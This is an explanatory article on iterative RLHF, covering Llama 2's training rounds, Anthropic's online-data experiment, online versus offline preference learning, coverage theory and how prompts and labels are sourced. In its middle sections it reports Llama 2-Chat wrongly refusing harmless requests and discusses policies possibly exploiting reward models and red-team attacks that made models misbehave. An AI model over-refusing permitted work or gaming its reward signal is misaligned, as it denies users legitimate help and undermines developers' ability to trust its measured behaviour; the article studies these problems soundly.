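Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The 14 batches average nearly three per version, but Touvron and colleagues do not say which batches went into which version.

The first four versions used rejection sampling fine-tuning alone. The most recent model generated the responses, and the best reward model available at the time scored them. The researchers do not say how many responses they sampled for each prompt, but they show that the best score keeps rising as the number of samples grows from 1 to 100, while the median stays flat. The gap between the best and median scores is roughly how much fine-tuning could improve the score.

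More samples bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. Ten times the computation gives about 60% more improvement, at least in reward model score.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated responses for this step. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the large model's best answers, which saved a lot of computation. Touvron and colleagues did not measure how well this worked compared with letting each model generate its own responses.

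Searching for a better response only works if the samples differ, which depends on the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score z, and the temperature T controls how strongly the model favours the highest-scoring tokens:

$$P(\text{token } i) \propto e^{z_i/T}$$

RLHF made the model's choices more concentrated, so it needed a higher temperature to produce the same variety. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 changes the chances of two tokens from 90% and 10% to about 84% and 16%. For an RLHF version sampling between 10 and 100 responses, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3. A setting tuned for the SFT model would have wasted part of the search, and Meta had to retune it as versions changed.

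Rejection sampling fine-tuning remained in use after Llama 2, including for Llama 3, Qwen2 and Apple's models, according to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

### How V3 lost its rhymes

Up to V3, each version learned only from the previous version's responses. The models kept improving overall, but the researchers noticed from reading V3's output that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

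Touvron and colleagues also mention that every new version started again from the base model, which may help explain the loss. If each version did start over, a skill could pass from V2 to V3 only through the V2 responses that the reward model selected. Anything missing from those responses had to be relearned from elsewhere or was lost.

This can happen abruptly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose V2 writes a well-rhymed poem one time in five. Ten samples will then include at least one on 89% of poetry prompts, and a good reward model can pick it out. If V2 writes one only one time in fifty, ten samples will include one on just 18% of prompts. On the rest, V3 learns from a poem without good rhymes, however good the reward model is.

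To fix the problem, Meta brought back the best samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. If V1 still rhymed one time in five, its samples would again include a rhymed poem for the reward model to select on most prompts. Touvron and colleagues report considerably better performance and say the change addressed the earlier losses, but they give no figures.

The Llama 2 paper treats the loss of rhyming ability as forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Interconnects instead calls it a form of overfitting to the reward model. The two explanations predict different results from the repair, which brought back the best samples from older versions. If the reward model had given rhyme low scores, rhymed poems would not have been among those samples, and the repair should have done little. The repair worked, which suggests that the reward model scored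 good rhymes highly and that V2 had mostly stopped producing them. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside Meta knows how the team scored and mixed the old samples.

The average reward-model score kept rising while the models got worse at writing poems, because poems were only a small part of what they had to write.

### V5 adds PPO

For V5, Meta first applied rejection sampling fine-tuning and then continued with PPO from the resulting checkpoint. Rejection sampling samples many responses to each prompt from the policy as it was before the update, whereas PPO samples one response per prompt from a policy already updated on earlier responses. Touvron and colleagues note that repeated rounds narrow this difference, because rejection sampling also gets a new policy to sample from each time.

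PPO needs a single reward, so Meta combined its two reward models with a rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The policy earned a reward for helpfulness only when the prompt had no safety tag and the response scored at least 0.15 for safety. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The prompt tags were meant to catch some of the rest.

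The researchers then converted the scores back to an unlimited range, rescaled them to a standard spread, and subtracted a KL penalty. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, including a 34-billion-parameter model that Meta did not release at the time because it had not finished safety testing. If one unit of the rescaled reward is one standard deviation, a divergence of 100 nats would lower a larger model's reward by half a standard deviation.

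Each PPO run took between 200 and 400 iterations, with early stopping based on held-out prompts. One iteration of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours, much less than the weeks spent collecting comparisons.

PPO added a further small gain in the comparison with ChatGPT, according to Interconnects' *Llama 2* (2023). Because V5 also benefited from four earlier rounds, the gain does not show which algorithm would do better from the same starting point.

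### How Meta chose between versions

At each round, the researchers trained several candidates with different settings and had to pick one. They used four checks.

The Llama 2 researchers first judged models by their average score from the latest reward models. This was fast, but the policies had been trained to raise scores of this kind. To check how far they could trust the scores, the researchers asked three annotators to rate responses on a seven-point scale. Average reward rose steadily with the human rating, though Interconnects points out that the spread around that average was still substantial.

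As a second check, the team scored responses with a more general reward model trained on a range of open datasets. If a policy had learned to exploit Meta's own reward models, its score from those models should have kept rising while its score from the general model stalled or fell. The team saw no such divergence and suggested that repeated updates might be preventing it. However, the two kinds of reward model were not independent, because Meta's own models had trained partly on open data. Mistakes they shared would not have shown up as disagreement, as with Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

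For major versions, Meta paid people to compare the models' responses. This was the most trustworthy check and the slowest.

The last check on each new version used the next batch of comparisons. For each new prompt, annotators chose between a response from the old version and one from the new version. Their choices became training data for the next reward model and also gave the new version's win rate over the old. Scialom says that Meta calculated this win rate whenever it updated the model. Even 10,000 comparisons, if they are independent, give a win rate accurate to about one percentage point, and most of Meta's batches were far larger. The prompts were also new, so the policy could not have trained on them.

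This method gives a result only after the new version has started generating data, so it can reveal a bad choice but not prevent it. It also measures performance on the prompts annotators wrote that week. Some of these were deliberate attacks and others exercised new skills, and they may differ from what ordinary users ask.

Meta tested safety separately through red teaming, in which more than 350 people tried to make the models misbehave. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta also tested each release candidate against attacks that had worked before, and on average a new candidate resisted 90% of them.

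### Was it as good as ChatGPT?

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using three kinds of judge, and the model's advantage shrank as the judges became more independent of its training:

| Judge | Prompts | Result for the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 on helpfulness, 1,586 on safety | Won more than 50% on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Won more than 60% with the latest version, a smaller lead than the reward models gave it |
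| People | About 4,000 on helpfulness | Won 36%, tied 31.5%, lost 32.5% |

The reward models could be expected to favour Llama 2-Chat because they had helped to train it. GPT-4 had no part in the training, and the researchers randomised the order of the responses to avoid another source of bias. The human evaluation was effectively a draw, with Llama 2-Chat winning 52.6% of the time when ties are excluded. The human judges were given different prompts from the other judges, which may explain some of the gap between their results and GPT-4's.

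Human comparisons also depend on how the evaluation is set up. In the main evaluation, both models received Llama 2-Chat's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that asked for safe, respectful and honest answers. When Meta removed the prompt for ChatGPT only, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%, a change larger than the margin between the two models. On single questions without follow-ups, its share rose to nearly 49%.

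Three people judged each pair, and they agreed least when the models were evenly matched, as these two were. The evaluation contained no coding or reasoning prompts. Scialom later said that Meta had not collected annotations for either, which is one reason other developers' fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 soon overtook Meta's in those areas.

### The refusals that the scores missed

Soon after the release, users complained that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests. Interconnects gives the examples of asking how to make spicy mayo and how to kill a process, which means stopping a computer program.

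In one experiment, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and gradually increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score improved greatly, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. But the model also wrongly refused more requests. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it still did so only about 0.05% of the time. Another 210 prompts sounded dangerous but were not, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The model refused up to 27% of these, according to Interconnects.

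The average helpfulness score, one of the main numbers Meta used to choose between candidates, barely reflected the problem because borderline prompts were rare in the test set. Meta could detect it only with a separate test written for that purpose. Interconnects attributes the problem to too much optimisation against imperfect reward models. The experiment suggests that the balance of the data was at least partly responsible, since refusals rose with the amount of safety data and the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

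### What the five versions cannot establish

Touvron and colleagues show that later versions beat earlier ones according to their reward models and GPT-4. They publish human comparisons with rival systems only for the final models, so outsiders cannot check how much people preferred V4 to V3, or V2 to V1.

Outsiders also cannot repeat the work, because Meta released the finished models but not the reward models, the comparisons, or the number of prompts each version trained on. Interconnects notes that the account gives no loss function for rejection sampling fine-tuning, although the team almost certainly used the standard SFT loss.

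The largest gap is that Meta never ran a control in which it collected a similar number of comparisons from the SFT model alone and trained a single version on them. The improvement from V1 to V5 could therefore come from repeating the loop or from having far more labels. Over the same period, prompts also became harder, V4 and V5 could learn from older samples, and V5 added PPO. After V3, Meta introduced Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning method that helps a model keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation. In Meta's test, a model without it recalled such an instruction only 10% of the time by the fourth turn, while a model with it succeeded every time for 20 turns. Some of the later gains may come from that method rather than the comparisons.

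A control would have been expensive at this scale, and Meta was trying to build a competitive product in a few months. Bai and colleagues had run a smaller controlled comparison at Anthropic the year before.

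## Does repeating the loop beat training once on the same number of labels?

Repeating the loop probably beats training once on the same number of labels. In 2022, Anthropic published a controlled experiment that tested two policies trained on the same number of comparisons. One policy's comparisons were all of the original model's responses, while the other's included newer models' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is direct evidence from human labels, but it comes from one pair of training runs. Many later studies use a model as the judge, and they often give the repeated version advantages besides repetition.

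Repeated training can beat training once for three reasons. People label responses from a more recent policy, so their choices apply to what the policy now writes. Each round adds a batch, so there are usually more labels. The repeated version may also use a separate reward model, while the one-shot version uses DPO. Only the first of these requires a repeated loop, because a developer could buy all the labels at the outset or train a reward model on a single batch.

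A study can isolate the effect of fresher responses only if it gives the iterated and one-time versions the same number of labels and the same kind of reward model, and few studies do. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, each round added labels for another 1,000 prompts. *RLHF Workflow* also used extra labels, though they are easier to miss. Collecting human feedback in every round would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a preference model on a varied set of open datasets and used it as the judge. Their policies therefore benefited from all the human labels in those datasets, whereas an offline run on one dataset would draw only on that dataset's labels.

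One-shot training may also do badly for reasons unrelated to stale data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proved under mild assumptions that DPO and similar losses cannot improve a policy where it is poor without making it worse where it is already ideal.

### Anthropic's controlled experiment

Bai and colleagues started with a 52-billion-parameter model that they had trained to behave as though every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Crowdworkers produced the base data by comparing this model's responses. For the second set, they compared responses selected by best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained on the base data. In the final phase, the weekly loop described earlier, they compared responses from recent RLHF policies.

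| Helpfulness data | Source of the responses | Comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, usually the best of 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

The last column shows how often the final reward model, trained on all three sets, predicted people's choices on held-out comparisons from each set. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to better responses, which are harder to tell apart. A shortage of data cannot explain the drop from 74% to 70%, since there were more rejection-sampling comparisons than base ones. It may have contributed to the drop to 67% on the online set, which was the smallest.

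Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the online data to earlier ones trained without it. But the comparison was unfair because the newer policies had about 20% more data and a reward model that could read 2,048 tokens of conversation instead of 1,024. Their PPO runs also reused each set of samples four times instead of once, which tends to make training more stable.

The extra data alone probably did little. A reward model's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, according to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. By that formula, 20% more comparisons of the same kind would raise accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

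To remove these differences, the researchers trained two more 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, for helpfulness only. They trained one policy's reward model on the base data, about 44,000 comparisons, and the other's on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets, for about the same total. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots from the two runs. Bai and colleagues plot the Elo scores and describe the policy trained on the mixture as "clearly preferred", but they don't state a win rate.

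Both runs had the same number of labels and an explicit reward model, so neither can explain the gap. The source of the responses is the most likely cause, but the runs also differed in other ways. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect its quality improved, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The two policies also trained on different prompts, because each used the conversations from its own comparisons, plus some that a model had written. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much of the gap was due to chance.

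Another limitation is that Anthropic needed more than 44,000 labels to produce the mixture, even though the two training sets were equal in size. It used the whole base set to train the reward model that picked the rejection-sampling responses, and it sampled the online responses from policies trained on the data available by then. A developer with only 44,000 labels would have to train the first new policy on perhaps 15,000 of them. That policy would probably be weaker and produce worse responses for the next batch.

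The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a label on a newer model's response was more useful than another label on the original model's, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that online training works. It doesn't show how much a developer gains by splitting a fixed number of labels into rounds. Google DeepMind's later comparison of one-shot, periodic and continuous training comes closer to addressing that question.

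Fresh labels did not make the reward model fully reliable either. Bai and colleagues converted its scores for the final online policies into predicted Elo ratings, which were well above the ratings calculated from crowdworkers' choices. Part of the discrepancy arose because the predictions were based on single responses to conversations that other models had begun, whereas in live tests the two competing models wrote the whole conversation. The rest may come from adding up score differences that are accurate only for similar responses, or from errors in the reward model.

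### Fresh responses without fresh labels

A policy can also train on its own new responses when people have labelled only one initial batch. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps.

The experiments used four public datasets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled the pairs. In the offline version, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online version, the same pairs trained a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled new pairs that the policy wrote during training.

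Both versions used IPO, a loss related to DPO that pushes the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target. Both count as one-shot RLHF here because all the gold labels come from the initial batch.

The online version generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. If anything, the experimental setup favoured the offline version, because the researchers tried many settings for it and kept the online settings fixed.

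Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap.

Online training may do better because the policy sees many more responses than the original dataset contains. To test whether this explains the advantage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on general chat, where the result came close to online training.

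The order of the pairs therefore mattered, and a pair was most useful when the policy was likely to write such responses at that point in training. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell as the shuffling increased. This is encouraging for batched training, where the responses are always slightly out of date.

The researchers also generated pairs with the finished online policies, which had very high win rates, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training begins. A developer who runs DPO from the SFT model in every round may therefore gain less from comparisons of the latest policy's responses than the quality of those responses suggests.

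**More accurate judgement.** Preference models predicted the gold model's choices better than policies did, but this does not seem to explain the gap, because policies that ranked responses more accurately did not write better ones. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they ranked only about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. Offline training had often made both responses in a pair less likely, and the rejected one even less likely, which improves the ranking without teaching the policy to write the preferred response.

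When the researchers replaced the IPO loss with plain fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, the gap remained on two of the three datasets they report. But with this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so for some methods the range of responses may matter more than their order.

The gap between online and offline training was smaller for policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but it closed slowly as policies grew. The gap between online training and shuffled online data closed faster on two of the three tasks, which again points to a larger role for the range of responses.

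These tests are good evidence that training on current responses helps in its own right. But only the online version had an explicit preference model, so the tests can't separate the effect of that model from the effect of training on current responses.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward model?

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) addresses that problem by studying iterative DPO, in which a preference model trained on the initial data labels new responses in each round. The preference model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, so in principle plain DPO on the same data should do equally well.

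In practice it did not. The researchers found that a separate preference model learned more from the same labels than a DPO policy of the same size. It estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of several responses.

The researchers suggest that DPO fits the labels too flexibly. A reward model built on Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, uses about 2,000 output parameters to turn its internal state into a score. A DPO policy uses about 103 million and adds up a term for every token. When the researchers replaced the training labels with coin flips, the DPO policy memorised them nearly perfectly, while the reward model stayed at chance. Real labels also contain noise, and a model that cannot memorise it has to learn the broader pattern.

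Their method, DP3O, gives an offline policy some of this benefit. It first trains an explicit preference model on the original pairs. For each pair, the model's estimate p̂ of the probability that people prefer the labelled winner helps set a target t:

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\,t\log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

Here p_θ is the policy's implied probability of the same choice, as in DPO. With α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, which sets the target to 1 for every winner. If the preference model gives the winner a 60% probability, the target is 0.6 with α = 0 and 0.8 with α = 0.5, so a near-tie changes the policy less than it would in ordinary DPO.

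The main experiment used policies of 2.8 billion parameters and single-turn prompts from Anthropic's public dataset. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. For every prompt, the policy generated eight responses and the reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives average win rates against the SFT model's responses and the preferred responses in the dataset.

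| Training signal | Original responses | New responses in each round |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| Separate model, best and worst only | – | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |
| Separate model, probabilities | 68.0% (DP3O) | 74.3% |

DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 hours for iterative DPO (42% less) and 0.92 hours for plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's. That is generous for this experiment, because DP3O closed only about half of the performance gap between plain and iterative DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they report results comparable to iterative DPO's in about half the time.

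The table also shows that new responses help even with a separate preference model. They added 3.5 points without one and 6.3 points with one that supplied probabilities. The preference model added 4.7 points on the original responses and 7.5 on new ones. Each made the other more useful, so neither Tang and colleagues' emphasis on sampling nor Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on the preference model fully explains the results.

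### Would this carry over to new human labels?

The reward model explains only part of the advantage of repeating the loop. DP3O shows that some of iterative DPO's lead over plain DPO comes from the reward model, and a developer can get that part without repeating the loop. But a one-shot system that uses PPO or rejection sampling already has a reward model. Both of Anthropic's controlled runs had one, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

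New human labels also add information, which a frozen preference model cannot do. If the initial data contain no sign that people dislike a certain kind of response, DP3O cannot distil that preference. Iterative DPO with a frozen preference model has the same problem, and further rounds can make it worse.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, iterative DPO did much worse than plain DPO when enough of the initial labels were wrong. When they flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than plain DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%, though DP3O did better than either, at 59.6%. With 45% flipped, plain DPO's win rate was 37.6%, while iterative DPO's fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% and then 11.3%, as each round trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes.

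In a loop with human judges, new labels could have corrected the reward model after the first round. The experiment omitted this step, so it measures the value of repeating policy training but provides little evidence about the value of repeating the labelling.

### What is coverage?

A theoretical argument for collecting new labels is based on coverage, the requirement that the data contain responses like those of the best policy. If the starting policy almost never writes such responses, labelers rarely see them, and most labels go to comparisons that do not matter.

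Suppose a prompt has two kinds of response, A and B. The starting policy writes B only 1% of the time, but people prefer B to A by 10 to 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies B's odds by 10² = 100, so that policy would write each kind about half the time.

In a batch of 1,000 pairs from the starting policy, only about 20 compare A with B. Suppose B wins 17 of them. DPO then estimates the preference at 17 to 3 and multiplies B's odds by (17/3)², or about 32, so the new policy writes B 24% of the time. This is still well short of the ideal, but it makes the next batch much more useful:

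| | Starting policy | After one round | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of B | 1% | 24% | 50% |
| Pairs in 1,000 that compare A with B | 20 | 370 | 500 |
| Coverage coefficient | 25 | 1.4 | 1 |

With 2,000 labels, collecting them all at once gives about 40 useful comparisons, while two rounds of 1,000 give about 390. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of useful comparisons, two rounds cut it to roughly a third of its one-shot level. This required no explicit exploration, because the few early labels on B were enough to make B more common.

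The coefficient in the last row follows the definition in Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They describe each response by d numerical features and write V(π) for the covariance of those features across a policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of a sampling policy π is the smallest C for which

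$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\, V(\pi)$$

where π* is the ideal policy. In other words, the ideal policy's responses never vary more than C times as much as the sampled ones, whichever combination of features one looks at. Variation matters because a comparison of two responses with identical features gives no information about which features people like. In the example there is one feature, whether the response is B, and its variance is 0.25 under the ideal policy and 0.0099 under the starting policy. The ratio is about 25.

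### The coverage improvement theorem

Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version of the loop. Each round takes n new pairs from the current policy, collects labels for them, and trains the next policy with DPO on that batch alone. They make four main assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labels come from the true preference probabilities.
- The ideal policy equals the starting policy reweighted by exp(θ*·φ), where φ is the vector of features, with length at most 1, and θ* is a vector of weights with length at most R.
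- The ideal policy's responses vary in every direction of feature space, with a variance of at least λ.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as a policy moves away from the ideal one. It is enough for the square root of the worst coefficient within a given distance to be a convex function of that distance.

Let C(R) be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance R of the ideal one. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the theorem uses the quantity

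$$\xi_n = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\,\eta^2\, n}\,\ln\frac{9\beta R K n}{\delta}$$

Here β is the KL coefficient, K is the number of rounds, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and η is any chosen number between 0 and 1. If the batch is large enough that ξ_n is below about 1/C(R), and R and √C(R) are at least of order 1/β, then with probability 1 − δ the final weights satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \max\!\Big(\frac{e^2}{\beta^2}\,\xi_n,\;\; R^2\,\eta^{2K}\Big)$$

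The second term shrinks by a constant factor each round. The first term falls roughly in proportion to 1/n and sets a floor that only larger batches can lower. Coverage no longer appears in the bound because after a few rounds the policy samples from a region where coverage is good, but coverage still determines how large each batch has to be.

Kim and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any one-shot method limited to the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² labels to bring the error down to ε. The loop needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, one-shot learning needs 100,000 labels and the loop needs about 3,900.

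Real savings are unlikely to be this large. The one-shot figure is for the hardest case, where the starting policy is chosen to have poor coverage. The constants are also very large. With βR = 1, 52e⁴ is about 2,800, and this is then multiplied by the number of features. The theorem is better evidence for how the advantage grows with the required accuracy than for how many labels a developer would save.

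It also shows that repetition doesn't remove the need for a first batch of at least about C labels, because all of that batch comes from the starting policy. In the example, if the first batch had contained no B, the second round would have begun no better than the first. Kim and colleagues avoid this requirement in theory by taking half of each batch from a fixed set of responses designed to vary as widely as possible. Two rounds are then enough, whatever the starting policy's coverage.

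This theory is in some tension with the shuffling experiment, in which a wider range of responses was usually not enough to match online training. In Kim and colleagues' model, training finds the best possible fit to each batch, so the order of the pairs within it makes no difference. Tang and colleagues trained neural networks in small steps, where order can matter a great deal. Coverage determines how much can be learned from the labels, but a model may learn less than that in a real training run.

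Kim and colleagues also ran experiments, but these do not test the theorem's claim about the number of labels. A reward model labelled new pairs for every prompt in every round, so the repeated version had five times as many labels in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts and three times as many in a chat experiment. On the summaries, policies trained for five rounds kept improving, while those trained for five passes over the first round's data stalled after one pass and then got worse. In the chat experiment, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test, rose from 39.8% after one round to 45.4% after three, compared with 41.3% after three passes of offline training.

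## Where do the prompts and preference labels for each round come from?

Each round needs new prompts and new judgements of the responses. The prompts come from annotators, users and language models. The judgements come from people, other models or automatic checks such as software tests. As of 2026, some large developers still pay people to compare responses to open-ended requests. In mathematics, automatic checks have replaced much of the human judging, and many open projects use AI judges because they cannot afford to pay people.

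Both supplies limit what the next version can learn, as Meta found after collecting no coding or reasoning comparisons for Llama 2.

### Who writes the prompts?

OpenAI asked its labelers to write prompts for the first version of InstructGPT because people rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3 models, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Some prompts were tasks the labeler chose, others gave an instruction with several worked examples, and the rest covered uses that customers had mentioned when they applied for access. Later, most prompts came from customers trying an early InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website.

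Prompts depend on the current model, much as responses do, because people ask for what they think it can handle. A developer who reuses prompts collected with an old version may miss requests that people only began to make once the model improved.

OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer, which kept heavy users from dominating the data. It also put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that no test prompt could be a near-copy of a training prompt from the same customer. Of the prompts used for the reward model, about 46% were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 3.5% were classification tasks. More than 96% of the data was in English.

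Users' prompts reflect real demand, but the labeler has to guess what the user wanted. OpenAI told its labelers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Anthropic's crowdworkers did not have this problem, because they judged responses to their own messages. But when Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers discouraged repetition, which they suspected pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations.

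Language models can write prompts in much larger numbers. This is most useful for policy training, because PPO and rejection sampling need prompts but no human labels. Anthropic got most of its PPO prompts from a language model. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for PPO, all from customers, and 33,000 for comparisons.

### Why does a fixed set of prompts become too easy?

A comparison is most informative when one response is good and the other is bad. If the policy handles a prompt well with probability p, the chance that two sampled responses differ in this way is 2p(1 − p). That chance is 50% when p is 50%, 18% when p is 90%, and 2% when p is 99%. As the policy improves, developers who reuse the same prompts therefore pay for more comparisons between two good answers. Prompts that are too hard also waste labels, since a policy that succeeds 2% of the time produces one good and one bad response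 only 4% of the time.

Developers respond by making prompts harder or aiming them at the model's known weaknesses. Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators for more complex prompts as the weeks went by, and both Meta and Anthropic had people write prompts intended to draw out harmful responses.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes how Apple automated part of this work for mathematics by using its model to turn a small set of problems into a much larger one. The model rephrased problems, or reversed them by supplying the answer and asking for one of the original numbers. It also wrote new problems that added complications or covered new topics. Apple then removed duplicates and used language models to check that each problem made sense and had a solution. It kept the problems with added complications only if they were above a difficulty threshold.

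But people find responses to harder prompts more difficult to judge. Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), found that graders disagreed about which response was better in about 20% to 30% of comparisons, usually when the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Graders who disagreed also tended to have trouble rating how helpful each response was on its own.

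Apple used this finding to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. It trained a separate reward model to estimate how consistent the different human judgements of a prompt's responses were. For example, a preference for response A is inconsistent with a higher helpfulness rating for B. From each group of prompts with similar meanings, Apple kept those with the most consistent judgements. Choosing within groups should stop easy topics from crowding out the rest.

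The new set of text prompts improved results over Apple's previous set by 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval, two automated tests, and by 5% on a mathematics test. Human graders' overall satisfaction rose by only 1.3% to 2.0%, depending on the region. The two sets may have differed in other ways, so the selection rule may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that developers should look for prompts that are hard for the policy but not for the judge. Such prompts become scarcer as the policy approaches the judge's ability.

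### Why sample responses from several models?

OpenAI described InstructGPT's collection and training steps as a cycle that it could repeat with the best current policy. In practice, most of the comparisons used responses from supervised policies and only some used responses from PPO policies, so InstructGPT was closer to one-shot RLHF than that description suggests.

Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so this method produced many comparisons quickly. But pairs from one ranking share responses. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on each response several times and overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one step. A dataset can therefore contain much less independent evidence than its number of pairs suggests.

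In its weekly phase, Anthropic ran RLHF policies side by side. They differed mainly in how many comparisons their reward models were trained on, though some also had different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The two responses in a comparison could come from the same policy or from different ones. Comparisons between policies also showed which one people preferred, so the researchers used the same labels for training and for monitoring progress.

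In 2024, Apple had people compare responses from a changing group of models, which it called an iterative teaching committee. For each batch of comparisons, the committee consisted of the most promising recent models from SFT, rejection sampling fine-tuning, DPO and similar methods, and reinforcement learning, together with the best models from earlier rounds. Apple then updated the reward model, trained a new set of models with all of these algorithms, and formed a new committee for the next batch. In its report, Apple described the use of a diverse set of strong models as one of the project's most important lessons.

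A mixed pool of models can give people more chances to show whether they like a habit. Suppose the latest policy ends 95% of its answers with an offer of further help, while an older model does so 50% of the time. Only 9.5% of pairs from the latest policy would differ in this respect, compared with 50% of pairs with one answer from each model. The experiments by Tang and colleagues also favour keeping an SFT model in the pool, since their offline policies learned more from pairs that included at least one of its responses.

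Sampling responses from a pool of models also has disadvantages. Responses from different models differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to learn which difference mattered to the labeler. And each response from an old model replaces one from the latest policy, where new errors are most likely to appear.

Apple also used its committee to generate training responses. Each member wrote several responses to every prompt, and the latest reward model picked the best one. This let Apple combine the strengths of different algorithms. It had found that methods which also learn from rejected responses, such as DPO and reinforcement learning, were better for mathematics and reasoning, while rejection sampling fine-tuning was better for writing and following instructions. Apple trained its small on-device model on more than a million responses chosen this way.

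### Buying human comparisons

Most companies buy human comparisons from specialist vendors. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, though larger ones vary widely. After signing, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task. The vendor then delivers the comparisons in weekly batches.

The first batches serve partly as a pilot. The developer inspects the labels, narrows down what it wants and revises the method. Lambert notes that developers throw out much of this early data, so a contract for six weekly batches might yield only four to train on. Developers also need a working training recipe before the contract begins. Without one, they can't tell whether a batch improves the model, and the next batch still arrives a week later.

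Outsiders rarely see the instructions given to labelers. OpenAI published InstructGPT's, which run to several pages on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. It later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. OpenAI also trained its labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It told them to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the finished policy.

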